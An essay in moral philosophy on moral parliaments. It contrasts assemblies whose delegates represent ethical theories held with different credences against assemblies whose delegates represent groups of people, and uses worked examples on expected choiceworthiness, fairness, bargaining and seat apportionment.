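# Moral parliaments: delegates for ethical theories and delegates for groups of people

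## The moral parliament and its two kinds of delegate

A moral parliament is a model for deciding what to do when one does not know which ethical theory is correct. A person imagines an assembly in which every theory she finds plausible has delegates, with more delegates for theories she is more confident in. The delegates bargain and vote, and she acts on the result. Philosophers at Oxford developed the model for the choices of a single person, but other writers have since used the same name for assemblies whose delegates represent groups of people. The two kinds of parliament can have the same voting rule, number of seats and figures throughout the calculation, so people can easily apply an argument about one to the other, whether or not it holds there.

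### Acting without knowing which theory is correct

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) describe a woman, Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry for dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least. Even if she knew exactly how the animals in each dish were affected, she would not know how much that matters. She thinks it 40% likely that only human welfare counts, 30% likely that the welfare of pigs counts too but that of clams is negligible, and 10% likely that the welfare of all animals counts. She gives the remaining 20% to the view that eating pork is wrong no matter what anyone gains by it.

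Those percentages are her credences. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her doubt is moral uncertainty, which differs from empirical uncertainty, such as doubt about whether it will rain, because no further fact about pigs or clams would settle it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, hold that this is the normal condition of anyone who thinks about ethics. They point out that a government could know every effect of a carbon tax and still not know how to weigh people not yet born against people alive now.

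Some philosophers answer that one should do whatever the true theory requires, and that there is nothing more to say. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, replies that this offers too little guidance. Kira is willing to do what the true theory requires, but she doesn't know which theory is true.

The simplest rule that does guide her is "my favourite theory": act on the theory in which you have the highest credence. Kira then eats the pork pie, although 60% of her credence lies with views on which the pie is wrong. Newberry and Ord object most strongly that the rule's verdict depends on how one counts theories. Suppose somebody is 90% sure of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, and 10% sure of egoism, the view that one should pursue one's own good. If she divides her utilitarian credence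 equally among ten varieties, each gets 9%, egoism becomes her favourite theory, and following the rule means doing what she is 90% sure is wrong. Kira's choice also depends on how she counts. If she splits the humans-only view into two versions, at 20% each, her favourite becomes the view that counts pigs but not clams, and she orders the linguine, even though the pie is still the better choice on both versions of the humans-only view.

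"My favourite theory" is also insensitive to the stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine an agent with 51% credence that one option is slightly better than another and 49% credence that it is enormously worse. Under this rule, the agent still chooses the first option.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, fixes both faults. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. Under MEC, one multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Standard decision theory treats uncertainty about facts, such as whether it will rain, in the same way, and MacAskill and colleagues defend a form of MEC as the default. Newberry and Ord expect it would lead Kira to choose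 the lentil curry, because the views that condemn the other dishes are plausibly also the ones on which this dinner matters most.

The sum needs a common scale, one that says how many units of Kira's enjoyment equal one breach of an absolute ban on pork. Philosophers have no agreed method for such an intertheoretic comparison, and some doubt that one is possible. Even with a common scale, a theory with enormous stakes can outweigh all the others. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Someone with a tiny credence in that theory might have to arrange her whole life around it. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism, and it and the problem of comparison are the main reasons for looking beyond MEC.

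### From credences to action

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, suggested the parliament in 2006 and developed it with his colleague Toby Ord. It first appeared in public in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009), where Bostrom reported that they had arguments against several existing solutions and some tricks for special cases, but otherwise only "a kind of metaphor". He thought the metaphor was roughly right, though not literally correct, and admitted that it left a good deal open. He illustrated it with a person who has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness. Her parliament would mostly serve her own interests. But the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence over most matters in return for a concession on the one they care about most, so she might donate part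 of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live as selfishly as before.

Greaves objected that the sketch specified neither a bargaining procedure nor a voting procedure. In a paper, she and Cotton-Barratt took a bargaining procedure from economic bargaining theory. Newberry and Ord specified both procedures, less formally, in a technical report twelve years after the post.

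In this version, each theory gets seats in proportion to the credence it is given. Kira's four views get 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates in a parliament of a hundred. A theory gets no extra seats for the high stakes it assigns to a question, which is meant to prevent fanaticism, and nobody has to convert one theory's values into another's. Each delegate votes individually, so it makes no difference whether the forty delegates for human welfare form one party or two parties of twenty.

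Next the delegates negotiate. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back an option that each of them finds tolerable. Then each delegate casts one vote, and Kira does whatever gets the most votes. Newberry and Ord would nonetheless have the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, so that even a majority has a reason to make concessions.

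Newberry and Ord think lentil curry is the most plausible outcome. Sixty delegates oppose the pie, ten of those also strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly objects to curry. They concede that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict. The linguine is at least as easy to defend. It is the second choice of the forty delegates for human welfare, the first choice of the thirty who count pigs but not clams, and acceptable to the twenty who object only to pork. The ten delegates for all animals have good reason to argue against it, but they have very little to offer in exchange if dinner is the only motion. If the parliament were settling a year of dinners, or the rest of Kira's life, they could give way on other matters in exchange for taking clams off the menu. The outcome therefore depends on the agenda as well as on the credences. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a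 broad agenda leaves more room for compromise but makes it much harder to work out what the delegates would agree on.

They also treat the parliament as a family of models that includes the older rules as special cases. "My favourite theory" is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. MEC is a parliament in which each delegate gives every option an honest score, without bargaining, and the option with the highest total wins.

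### Delegates who speak for people

In political theory, a delegate is a representative who acts as a mouthpiece for constituents and tries to do what they would do themselves. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a study of language models as political representatives, contrasts delegates with representatives who follow their own judgement, the role Edmund Burke claimed before the electors of Bristol in 1774. The delegates in Kira's parliament are also mouthpieces, but they represent theories rather than people, so they have no constituents who can be asked whether a delegate has represented them correctly or who can complain if it hasn't.

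Under the second interpretation of the moral parliament, each delegate represents a group of people, and each group receives seats according to its size. A group may be a single person. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent interviews a participant, keeps a lasting record of her views, and writes an opinion on her behalf whenever a deliberation calls for one.

Writers sometimes switch between the two readings without saying so. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks proposes that an AI system might settle moral questions by simulating a parliament of stakeholders with different values. He cites real parliaments, where representatives sit in proportion to how many people hold each ideology. In the next paragraph, the delegates stand for moral theories, and their number depends on how likely each theory is to be true.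 In his example, "people think" utilitarianism has roughly a 40% chance of being true, and Kantian ethics and virtue ethics roughly 30% each. This could describe a population in which everyone is unsure in the same way. After the paragraph on ideologies, a reader could as easily picture a population split into three camps, each convinced of its own theory. A page of Hendrycks's textbook, *Moral Uncertainty*, includes both readings in a single phrase, a parliament "representing important moral views or stakeholders".

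This mistake is easy to make because Newberry and Ord invite the comparison with a real parliament. They write that the likeness is "more than skin-deep", since both exist to balance competing interests and to reconcile people, or theories, that differ over fundamental values. Plato pictured the state as the soul writ large, and they present their model as the "state writ small". They also warn that political theory has no agreed account of the best parliament, so fully specifying the moral one might be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government.

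The mathematics also comes from tools made for groups of people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare a morally uncertain agent to a group that disagrees, because her inner parts conflict but she can act only as a whole. They then apply bargaining theory with moral theories as the players, "rather than people, as in the ordinary application". MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter to the analogy with social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) goes further and formalises the whole subject as social welfare aggregation, with theories in place of citizens. The formulas still work if they are applied to people again, but the reasons philosophers have given for using them on theories may not apply to people.

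### One fund on both readings

A small example shows how much the two readings have in common. A fund must be spent in one of three ways. View P has a weight of 70 and view Q a weight of 30. P might be the view that human poverty comes first, and Q the view that the suffering of farm animals does. Option A gives everything to poor households, option B gives everything to a campaign against factory farming, and option C pays to eradicate a disease that affects both people and livestock.

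| Option | Value on P's scale (weight 70) | Value on Q's scale (weight 30) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 |

On each scale, 1 marks the best of the three options and 0 the worst. The score of 0.8 means that, according to P, option C is exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B. According to Q, C is exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of A. The table does not show whether the step from 0 to 1 matters more on P than on Q. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt analyse a similar case, with 0.7 in place of 0.8.

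On the first reading, one trustee controls the fund, and the weights are her credences, 0.7 in P and 0.3 in Q. Under "my favourite theory" she chooses A. If she uses MEC and treats the two scales as equal, A scores 0.7, B scores 0.3 and C scores 0.8, so she chooses the compromise, C. That result depends on the assumption about the scales. If a point on Q's scale is worth ten points on P's, A still scores 0.7, but B scores 3 and C scores 2.96, so she chooses B. C scores highest only when a point on Q's scale is worth between about 0.6 and 9.3 points on P's.

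On the second reading, the fund belongs to a hundred people, seventy of them sure of P and thirty sure of Q. If they vote without bargaining and the largest group wins, the result is A. If we instead score each option by each person's own view, using equal scales, and add up the scores, A gets 70, B gets 30 and C gets 80. These are the trustee's figures multiplied by a hundred. Her difficulty with the scales becomes the old problem of comparing one person's gain with another's.

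The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but a conclusive argument for P would affect them differently. If the trustee comes across one, her credence in Q falls to zero, Q's delegates lose their seats, and she has no reason left to prefer C to A. If an onlooker comes across the same argument while the hundred are deliberating, the thirty people are still in the room, they still believe Q, and part of the money is still theirs. The truth of P doesn't settle whether they can insist on C.

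## Hedging and fairness as reasons for proportional influence

Whether the thirty can insist on C depends on why they have a share of influence. Both parliaments give influence in proportion to weight, but a defender of that rule would have to explain it differently in each. The natural explanation is fairness among people and hedging for the trustee. Hedging means choosing so as to limit how badly one does if one's favoured theory is false.

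### The argument from claims

Written out in steps, the case for keeping the two explanations apart is this:

1. People who share a decision each have a claim to influence over it, and the others wrong a person if they ignore her claim.
2. A theory has no claims. Nobody wrongs utilitarianism by acting on some other view.
3. So influence for a theory can't be a way of treating the theory fairly. It serves the agent, who wants to act well and doesn't know which theory is correct.
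4. How much a theory's share does for the agent depends on how likely the theory is to be true. What people owe a person does not depend on how likely her opinions are to be true.
5. So a rule that rests on fairness needs a new justification when someone applies it to theories, and a rule that rests on hedging needs a new one when someone applies it to people.

Step 5 doesn't show that the two parliaments need different rules. The same rule might have one good defence for people and another for theories, but anyone who proposes it for both parliaments has to give both defences.

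Philosophers dispute step 1. Li (2022) defends a similar claim, that people's equal moral standing is a ground for giving them equal votes. Ronald Dworkin and David Estlund have challenged that link, and Steven Wall has argued for plural voting, in which some citizens have more votes than others. Li argues against Wall that people's interest in being equal authors of their political community is part of what equal citizenship means. If that is right, everyone should have an equal vote, but it doesn't follow that everyone should have proportional influence, because thirty people with equal votes can lose to seventy every time. The case for proportional influence also requires an account of what is fair when claims compete.

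In "Fairness" (1990), the philosopher John Broome distinguishes claims from other reasons why a person should have some good. A claim is a duty owed to that person. He gives the example of a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. One candidate's talents make success more likely. They are a reason to send her, possibly a decisive one, but they don't weaken her claim to be spared, which is as strong as anyone else's. For Broome, fairness concerns only claims and requires people to satisfy them in proportion to their strength. When claims are equal and the good can't be divided, a lottery is partly fair because it gives each claimant a chance.

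In the parliament of people, the truth of P is like the candidate's talents. It may be a very good reason to spend the money on poor households, but it does not change the claims of the thirty who believe Q.

Broome's principle supports seats in proportion to numbers only if people's claims are claims to a share of control. Li's interest in equal authorship is roughly a claim of that kind. Suppose the trustees can divide the fund between options A and B, and that the value of each is proportional to the money it receives. If each of the hundred people has an equal claim to control over the money, each controls a hundredth, and the groups get 70% and 30%. But suppose each has an equal claim to see the money spent as she thinks right. A 70/30 division then satisfies the claims of the seventy to a degree of 0.7 and those of the thirty to a degree of 0.3, so equal claims are satisfied unequally.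 An even split gives everyone 0.5, and would do so even if the groups had ninety-nine members and one. Option C, which gives everyone 0.8, is better still.

The other half of the argument, that hedging doesn't carry over to people, draws on John Rawls. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation for the sake of better health later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that classical utilitarianism extends this reasoning from one life to a whole society, as though one person's gain could make up for another's loss. He concluded that utilitarianism fails to take the distinction between persons seriously, and philosophers now call this point the separateness of persons. When the trustee chooses option A, the score of 0.7 is her own expectation, and she is the one who will turn out to have acted well or badly. When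 the hundred people get option A, seventy have 1, thirty have 0, and nobody has 0.7. This is a reason not to decide the matter by adding up scores, though it doesn't settle what share the thirty should have.

### Fifty defeats in a row

Suppose a view with a weight of 10 and a view with a weight of 90 disagree about fifty decisions. Each decision has two options, one for each view, and all fifty matter equally on both views. The parliament decides by majority, so the delegates for the smaller view lose every time. If they instead had a one in ten chance of prevailing each time, they could expect to win about five decisions, and the probability of losing all fifty would be about 0.5%.

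If the delegates represent people, ten of the hundred have never had their way. They can't complain just because they lost a vote, since somebody had to lose it. A defender of majority rule can add that they had the same votes as everyone else. That is a good answer where alliances shift, because a person who loses today will probably be in the majority on something else tomorrow, but these ten will keep losing. The other ninety could have let them decide five of the fifty questions. On Broome's account, the ten have had none of their claims satisfied, while the ninety have had theirs satisfied in full. The ten therefore have a complaint against the ninety, and it grows with each vote. This conclusion depends on the premise that people have claims to some influence over results, which someone who thinks an equal vote is all a person can claim will deny.

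Now suppose that the hundred delegates represent one woman's credences, and that she has 10% credence in the view that always loses. No group of people can complain about losing, though her policy could still be a bad one. If she always acts on the likelier view, she can expect to be right in forty-five of the fifty decisions. If she lets the other view decide five of them, she can expect to be right in 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 5, or forty-one. Sharing lowers the expected number of right decisions by four, but it guarantees that she is right at least five times. Always following the likelier view carries a 10% chance of being wrong all fifty times.

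She can't count on her mistakes to average out. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd 2022) contrasts moral uncertainty with a long series of bets on a die. The rolls are independent, so over enough of them the policy with the highest expected value will almost certainly come out ahead. But a theory that is right about one choice is right about every other choice of exactly the same type, so the woman's fifty choices are in effect a single bet.

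Lloyd uses this against those who would treat moral uncertainty just like uncertainty about facts. It does remove one argument for always backing the likelier view, but I don't think it is an argument for sharing influence, because some uncertainty about facts has the same structure. Suppose a doctor must give each of fifty patients one of two drugs, and she is 90% sure that the first is the one that works. She too would be right or wrong about all fifty together. Unless she could learn something from comparing the drugs, it would be odd for her to give five patients the one she thinks probably won't help.

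She should be troubled if she follows the larger view in a decision that matters far more on the smaller one. If she can compare the two scales, and one of the fifty decisions matters more than nine times as much on the smaller view as on the larger, then under MEC she should follow the smaller view in that decision. Following the larger view there would be a mistake by her own standards. She would have no reason to regret following it in the other forty-nine decisions.

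The two readings also differ over whether past losses must be made up later. Suppose that after the thirtieth decision, the woman finds a conclusive argument against the smaller view. Her credence in it falls to zero, and she owes it nothing for the thirty decisions it lost. Lloyd's model lets theories make agreements about future decisions, but these lapse to the extent that the agent gives up the theory, so that the "dead hand" of her past credences doesn't govern her. But if ten people have a complaint because they lost thirty votes, the majority can't cancel it by becoming more confident in its own view.

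There may be victims on the first reading as well. If the smaller view is that farm animals have claims on us, and that view is true, the woman has wronged animals fifty times. But their complaint is about how she treated them, and it would be just as strong if her credence had been 1%. Letting that view decide five times would still leave forty-five wrongs. One could reply that she owes possible claimants some consideration, in proportion to the chance that they have claims. This is probably the closest fairness comes to supporting seats for theories, and it covers only theories about what we owe to others, so it does not support a seat for egoism.

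### Dividing a fortune

The best case for proportional influence among theories comes from the Torn Up example in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025), in which Jane is giving away her fortune. On one moral theory she should pay for deworming pills for children far away, and on another she should support local soup kitchens. She has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second. On each theory, a dollar does five times as much good at the recommended charity as at the other.

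Let *d* be the percentage of her money that goes to deworming. The value of her gift is 5*d* + (100 − *d*) = 100 + 4*d* on the first theory, and *d* + 5(100 − *d*) = 500 − 4*d* on the second. If the two scales are comparable and use the same unit, its expected value is 0.6(100 + 4*d*) + 0.4(500 − 4*d*) = 260 + 0.8*d*.

| Share to deworming | Value on the first theory | Value on the second theory | Expected value |
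|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 100 | 340 |
| 60% | 340 | 260 | 308 |
| 50% | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 0% | 100 | 500 | 260 |

Expected value rises with every dollar given to deworming, so MEC gives deworming all the money. It would do the same if Jane's credences were 51% and 49%, but it would give everything to the soup kitchens if they were 49% and 51%. It would also give everything to the soup kitchens at the original credences if a unit on the second scale were worth more than one and a half units on the first.

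MEC can recommend a split if the returns to each charity diminish. For example, if each theory valued only its own charity, and that value grew with the logarithm of the money, the best division would be exactly 60/40. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that this match with the proportional split is a coincidence, since it occurs only if returns diminish at just the right rate.

They think Jane should divide her money 60/40 anyway. Their general principle, Proportionality, is to use x% of one's resources as a theory recommends if one has x% credence in it. They add that philanthropists already appear to follow it in giving away billions of dollars. They also acknowledge that the case favours the principle, because the two charities don't interfere with each other and because, on both theories, the stakes are high compared with the other decisions Jane will face.

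Hedging doesn't explain why Jane should split the money 60/40. If she wants above all to limit how badly she does, she should split it evenly, which guarantees her 300 whichever theory is true. An even split would still be the cautious choice if her credences were 90% and 10%. The more she cares about expected value, the more she should give to deworming, up to the whole fortune. Some degree of caution would lead her to a 60/40 split, but hedging gives her no reason to choose that degree over another.

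Kaczmarek and colleagues get the figure from a market model in which each theory owns a share of Jane's money equal to her credence in it. Lloyd, who had earlier proposed a similar model, calls this share the theory's "fair share". People could have claims to shares like these, but Jane's theories have no claim to her money, so the model assumes the proportional split that needed defending.

Another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases shows the difference between owners and theories more clearly. Jane is now equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which she should fund a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people, on which she should fund contraception. If she gives half to each, the two gifts cancel out. Both views rank funding bed nets against malaria above doing nothing. Two people who each owned half the money might refuse to cooperate and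 waste it all, and each could at least say that the money was hers to waste, but Jane can't say this for her theories because they don't own the money. Kaczmarek and colleagues agree that she should buy the nets, and in their model the theories' representatives reach that result by bargaining.

The remaining support for 60/40 is the intuition that it is sensible. Lloyd discusses the possibility that this intuition is a bias. Savers often spread their money evenly over whatever funds they are offered, so they put four-fifths into bonds if the provider lists four bond funds and one stock fund, but only one-fifth if it lists one bond fund and four stock funds. In at least some experiments, people also divide resources in proportion to the probabilities when only facts are uncertain, and there it looks like a bias. Lloyd replies that the intuition about moral theories survives reflection far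 better than any similar intuition about facts. Readers who don't find this when they reflect have little reason to accept the 60/40 split.

### Fairness among theories

Several philosophers have nonetheless treated theories much like voters. MacAskill's analogy between moral uncertainty and social choice is the most general version. In their chapter on it, MacAskill and colleagues match theories to individuals, choiceworthiness to utility, and MEC to utilitarianism. Each theory counts in proportion to the agent's credence in it, much as member states have votes in proportion to their populations. MacAskill and colleagues write that the aim in both problems is to find the best compromise.

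They illustrate this with Julia, a judge who is very confident that a man on trial for murder is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, he will go free later, with much less risk of a riot. She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks conviction first, then retrial, then acquittal. She has 34% credence in a common-sense view that ranks retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31% in a view that ranks acquittal first, then retrial, then conviction. Under "my favourite theory" she convicts him. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for each option below it in a theory's ranking, subtracts one for each option above it, and weights the result by her credence in that theory. Retrial scores 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60.

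A panel of a hundred judges, divided 35, 34 and 31, would reach the same result under the same rule. The analogy is therefore useful when theories only rank the options, because it supplies a method where MEC has nothing to add up. But anyone who relies on it assumes that a compromise is worth having for the same reasons in both cases, and MacAskill and colleagues depart from it when choosing between voting rules.

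Voting theorists regard Condorcet methods, which elect any option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, as the gold standard. One attraction is that voters seldom gain by lying about their preferences, but MacAskill and colleagues give this no weight because a theory can't lie. They also count a known flaw of these methods as decisive. In one of their examples, a military commander becomes more confident in a theory, and a Condorcet method then switches to an option that is worse according to that theory. They say this flaw matters more for theories than for voters, because real electorates rarely change in size but credences ought to change often. So the same formula can be applied to theories, but using it there needs a new justification.

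Ted Lockhart appealed to fairness more directly in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), where he proposed a principle of equity among moral theories. In any decision, each theory's best option counts as equally good, and each theory's worst option counts as equally bad. Adding up the scores in the table for the fund applies this principle, because each scale runs from 0 to 1. Lockhart compared the principle to counting every qualified voter's vote equally, however strongly each voter feels.

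Andrew Sepielli objected in 2013 that the choice of best and worst options is arbitrary, since one could as well equate the distance between the best option and the average one. Amartya Sen had made a similar objection decades earlier to the corresponding rule for people. Sepielli's other objection applies only to theories. As MacAskill and colleagues put it when discussing his criticism, "one can be unfair to a person", but not to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, representing it that way is not unfair to it. People get equal votes because they have equal standing, and Lockhart's comparison applies the rule to theories without that basis. His principle does put theories on a common scale, which may be useful if they have none of their own, but that justification is separate from fairness.

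MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) develop that other justification in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They start from a principle of "equal say", that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. They argue that the best way to achieve this is to rescale the theories so that each has the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores spread around their average.

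Suppose that two theories each score ten options from 0 to 1. On the first theory, five options score 1 and five score 0. On the second, one option scores 1, one scores 0 and eight score 0.5. Lockhart's method treats the distance from best to worst as the same on both theories. Equalising the variance instead makes that distance about 2.2 times as large on the second theory as on the first, because eight of the second theory's scores equal its average, which gives it a lower variance before rescaling.

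The difference can matter a great deal. In one of MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's cases, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If she treats the best possible options on the two theories as equally good and the worst as equally bad, lying is as bad on the first theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the second. She must therefore not lie, even if her credence in the ban is only 0.000001%.

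They justify equal say by appeal to neutrality. If an agent is very confident in a theory, whichever theory it is, the agent's decision rule should not generally recommend acts that are very bad on that theory. This reason is about serving the agent and doesn't require theories to have claims to fair treatment. For people, they give a different reason for the same kind of rescaling. A person with enormously strong preferences could dominate every collective decision, which might seem unfair to the others. They also consider the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare, but they think it is relevant if theories have no common scale, or if the agent has decided to limit the power of extreme theories.

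Equal say is thus the most successful of these attempts to give theories proportional weight, but a theory can have proportional weight in the sum without getting a proportional share of the outcome. The view that lost fifty decisions in a row, for example, could have had equal say throughout. In Torn Up, the two theories are mirror images, so they already have the same variance over the ways Jane could divide her money. Unless their variances differ elsewhere, rescaling changes nothing, and the whole fortune still goes to the theory with 60% credence.

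Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a share of the outcome by appealing to the value of compromise. They find it more attractive to respond to moral uncertainty by selecting the best compromise between theories than the best gamble on them, and they cite MacAskill's analogy in support. They say this is a reason to look beyond MEC, but not a fatal objection to it. Their argument shows that one can consistently reject the comparison with gambling, but it assumes that a compromise between theories is valuable in itself. A compromise between people allows each of them to live with the result. Lloyd suggests, as a metaphor, that being morally uncertain feels like being pulled in different directions by parts of oneself. If that were literally true, the parts might be owed something.

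### Persons as uncertain states

The economist John Harsanyi tried to turn the question of fairness between people into a question about one person's choice under uncertainty. In papers of 1953 and 1955, he asked how an impartial observer would choose between arrangements for a society. The observer imagines that she has an equal chance of becoming each member of the society, and she chooses as she would in any other gamble. If she is rational in the standard sense, she maximises her expected utility, which is the same as maximising the members' average utility.

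In the fund example, this gives each of the hundred people's positions a probability of 1%. The observer's expected values for the three options are then the same as the trustee's, and she has the same reason to add up the scores, because she too is hedging against uncertainty. If Harsanyi is right, the step from theories to people needs no new justification.

But the observer wouldn't choose proportional influence. Under majority rule, she has a 90% chance of being in the majority and a 10% chance of being one of the ten who lose all fifty decisions. She can expect to win forty-five decisions under that rule, but only forty-one if the ten decide five times. If every victory is worth the same to her, she would choose majority rule even though the ten always lose. She would choose proportional influence only if losing every time harmed people more than the sum of the separate losses. Harsanyi's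 argument unites the two readings, but it removes the reason that people seemed to have for proportional shares.

The argument also requires that the observer can compare one person's utility with another's, which raises the same problem of scales that the trustee faces. It requires, too, that her choice under ignorance settles what actual people owe each other once they know who they are. Rawls's objection applies to this second assumption. The observer can weigh her chance of winning against her chance of losing because both are hers, but the ten people who lose never had a chance of being among the ninety.

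Another economist, Peter Diamond, raised a related problem in 1967. Suppose two people have an equal need for a single indivisible good. Average utility is the same whether the good simply goes to the first person or a coin toss decides who gets it, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between the two options. Most people think the coin toss is fairer. Broome can explain why, since only the coin toss gives both claimants a chance.

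Harsanyi's argument is also hard to apply here because the members of this parliament disagree about morality. The argument fits best when members want things for themselves, such as income or medical care. The thirty people who wanted to spend the fund on farm animals lose no money if it goes to poor households instead. The observer has to decide whether the defeat of a person's moral convictions is a loss to that person. If she decides that it isn't, she leaves their votes out of her calculation and has to ask instead whether their convictions are true.

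## How seats are shared out

Proportional influence, however it is justified, requires a method for turning credences or headcounts into seats. The same formulas work for both, but credences and headcounts change for different reasons.

### What moves a seat

The allocation of seats in the trustee's parliament changes whenever her credences do. Suppose it has a hundred seats, and she reads an argument that gives her good reason to raise her credence in Q from 30% to 45%.

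MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether a decision rule should use the credences an agent actually has or the ones she ought to have, given her evidence. If a trustee dismisses the argument for no good reason, her allocation of delegates is still correct by her actual credences, but it gives P fifteen too many by the credences she ought to have.

That second kind of mistake can't occur in a headcount, because the thirty people who believe Q count as thirty however badly they defend it. An argument against Q changes the allocation of seats only if it changes people's minds and the delegates represent people who share a view. If the delegates represent districts, people who change their minds still live in the same district, so each district keeps the same number of seats.

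### What counts as one theory

The trustee also has to decide what counts as one theory. The verdict of "my favourite theory" depends on how theories are divided, which is why egoism prevailed over the ten varieties of utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Torpman tried to solve this problem in 2014 by proposing that two theories count as versions of the same theory only if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ.

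MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who can give either a larger total benefit, unequally shared, or a slightly smaller one, equally shared. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. She isn't sure how much more, so she spreads her 98% over ninety-eight versions of prioritarianism that disagree only in very rare cases. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's test, these are ninety-eight separate theories with 1% each. Utilitarianism, at 2%, is then her favourite theory, so she chooses the unequal distribution even though she is 98% sure it is wrong.

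In a parliament of a hundred, prioritarianism has ninety-eight delegates however Tracy counts its versions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a bargaining rule with no seats, but dividing a theory into identical copies doesn't change its weight there either. They call this clone independence. The rule raises each theory's gain to the power of the agent's credence in that theory, then multiplies the results together. If the agent has credences of 0.5 and 0.48 in two identical copies of a theory, and each copy gains *x*, together they contribute *x*^0.5 × *x*^0.48 = *x*^0.98, the same as the undivided theory.

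It holds only if an agent who splits a theory into versions also splits her credence in that theory among them. Suppose Tracy thinks of a ninety-ninth version of prioritarianism. The credence she gives it should normally come from the other ninety-eight. If she takes it from utilitarianism instead, she becomes more confident in prioritarianism as a whole, and thinking of another version gives her little reason for that.

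### Ten seats for 53, 24 and 23

Clone independence also requires exact shares, which a small parliament can't always provide. For example, if three views with weights of 53, 24 and 23 share ten seats, they are entitled to 5.3, 2.4 and 2.3 seats.

The largest remainder method, which Alexander Hamilton proposed in 1792 for the American House of Representatives, first gives each group the whole number of seats in its entitlement. Here that fills nine seats (five, two and two). The tenth goes to the group of 24, which has the largest fraction left over.

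The D'Hondt method instead divides each group's weight by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives one seat for each of the ten highest results, as *The Maximin Support Method* (2016) explains. The group of 53 gets six seats, because its sixth result, 53/6 or about 8.8, is still in the top ten. The group of 24 gets two, because its third result, 8, is just below the top ten.

| Weight | Exact entitlement | Seats by largest remainder | Seats by D'Hondt |
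|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5.3 | 5 | 6 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 3 | 2 |
| 23 | 2.3 | 2 | 2 |

The tenth seat matters if the parliament decides by majority. With six seats the largest group wins every vote, but with five the other groups can tie it.

If the weights are numbers of people, someone has a complaint whichever method is used. Under the largest remainder method, the group of 24 gets three delegates, one for every eight people, while the group of 23, with only one person fewer, gets two, one for every 11.5. Under D'Hondt, the group of 24 has one delegate for every twelve people, while the group of 53 has one for fewer than nine. EPRS (2024), the European Parliament's research service, acknowledges that D'Hondt tends to favour the largest lists at the expense of the others, but says that it helps majorities to form. That is a reason to use it here, since 53 of the 100 people are a majority. But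 Broome distinguishes reasons of this kind from claims, and this one does nothing to satisfy the claims of the 24.

Broome's account suggests a lottery instead, because the tenth seat can't be divided and every group has a partial claim to it. The three groups could draw for it with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. Each would then get its exact entitlement on average, which *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment* (2024) calls ex-ante proportionality. Two groups would still go without the seat, but they would have had a fair chance of getting it.

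If the weights are one person's credences, nobody has grounds to complain about rounding, and she can avoid it by adding seats. A hundred seats are enough if every credence is a whole percentage. If some credences involve fractions of a percent, Newberry and Ord suggest multiplying them all by the same number, chosen so that every theory gets a whole number of delegates. The choice of method then makes no difference. *Proportional Consistency of Apportionment Methods* (2023) calls a method weakly proportional if it gives every group its exact entitlement whenever all the entitlements are whole numbers, as both the largest remainder method and D'Hondt do. In the parliament for groups of people, a percentage point represents a person, but few people can measure their confidence in a moral theory that precisely, so she also has less reason to care about the gap between 24 and 23.

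She does have a reason not to keep the parliament at ten seats, because rounding brings back the problem with counting theories. If she divides the view with 53% credence into two equal variants, the largest remainder method gives them three seats each, so the view has six seats instead of five. If she describes it in more detail, as ten equal variants, D'Hondt gives them two seats in total instead of six and gives each rival four, even though she still thinks the view more likely than not.

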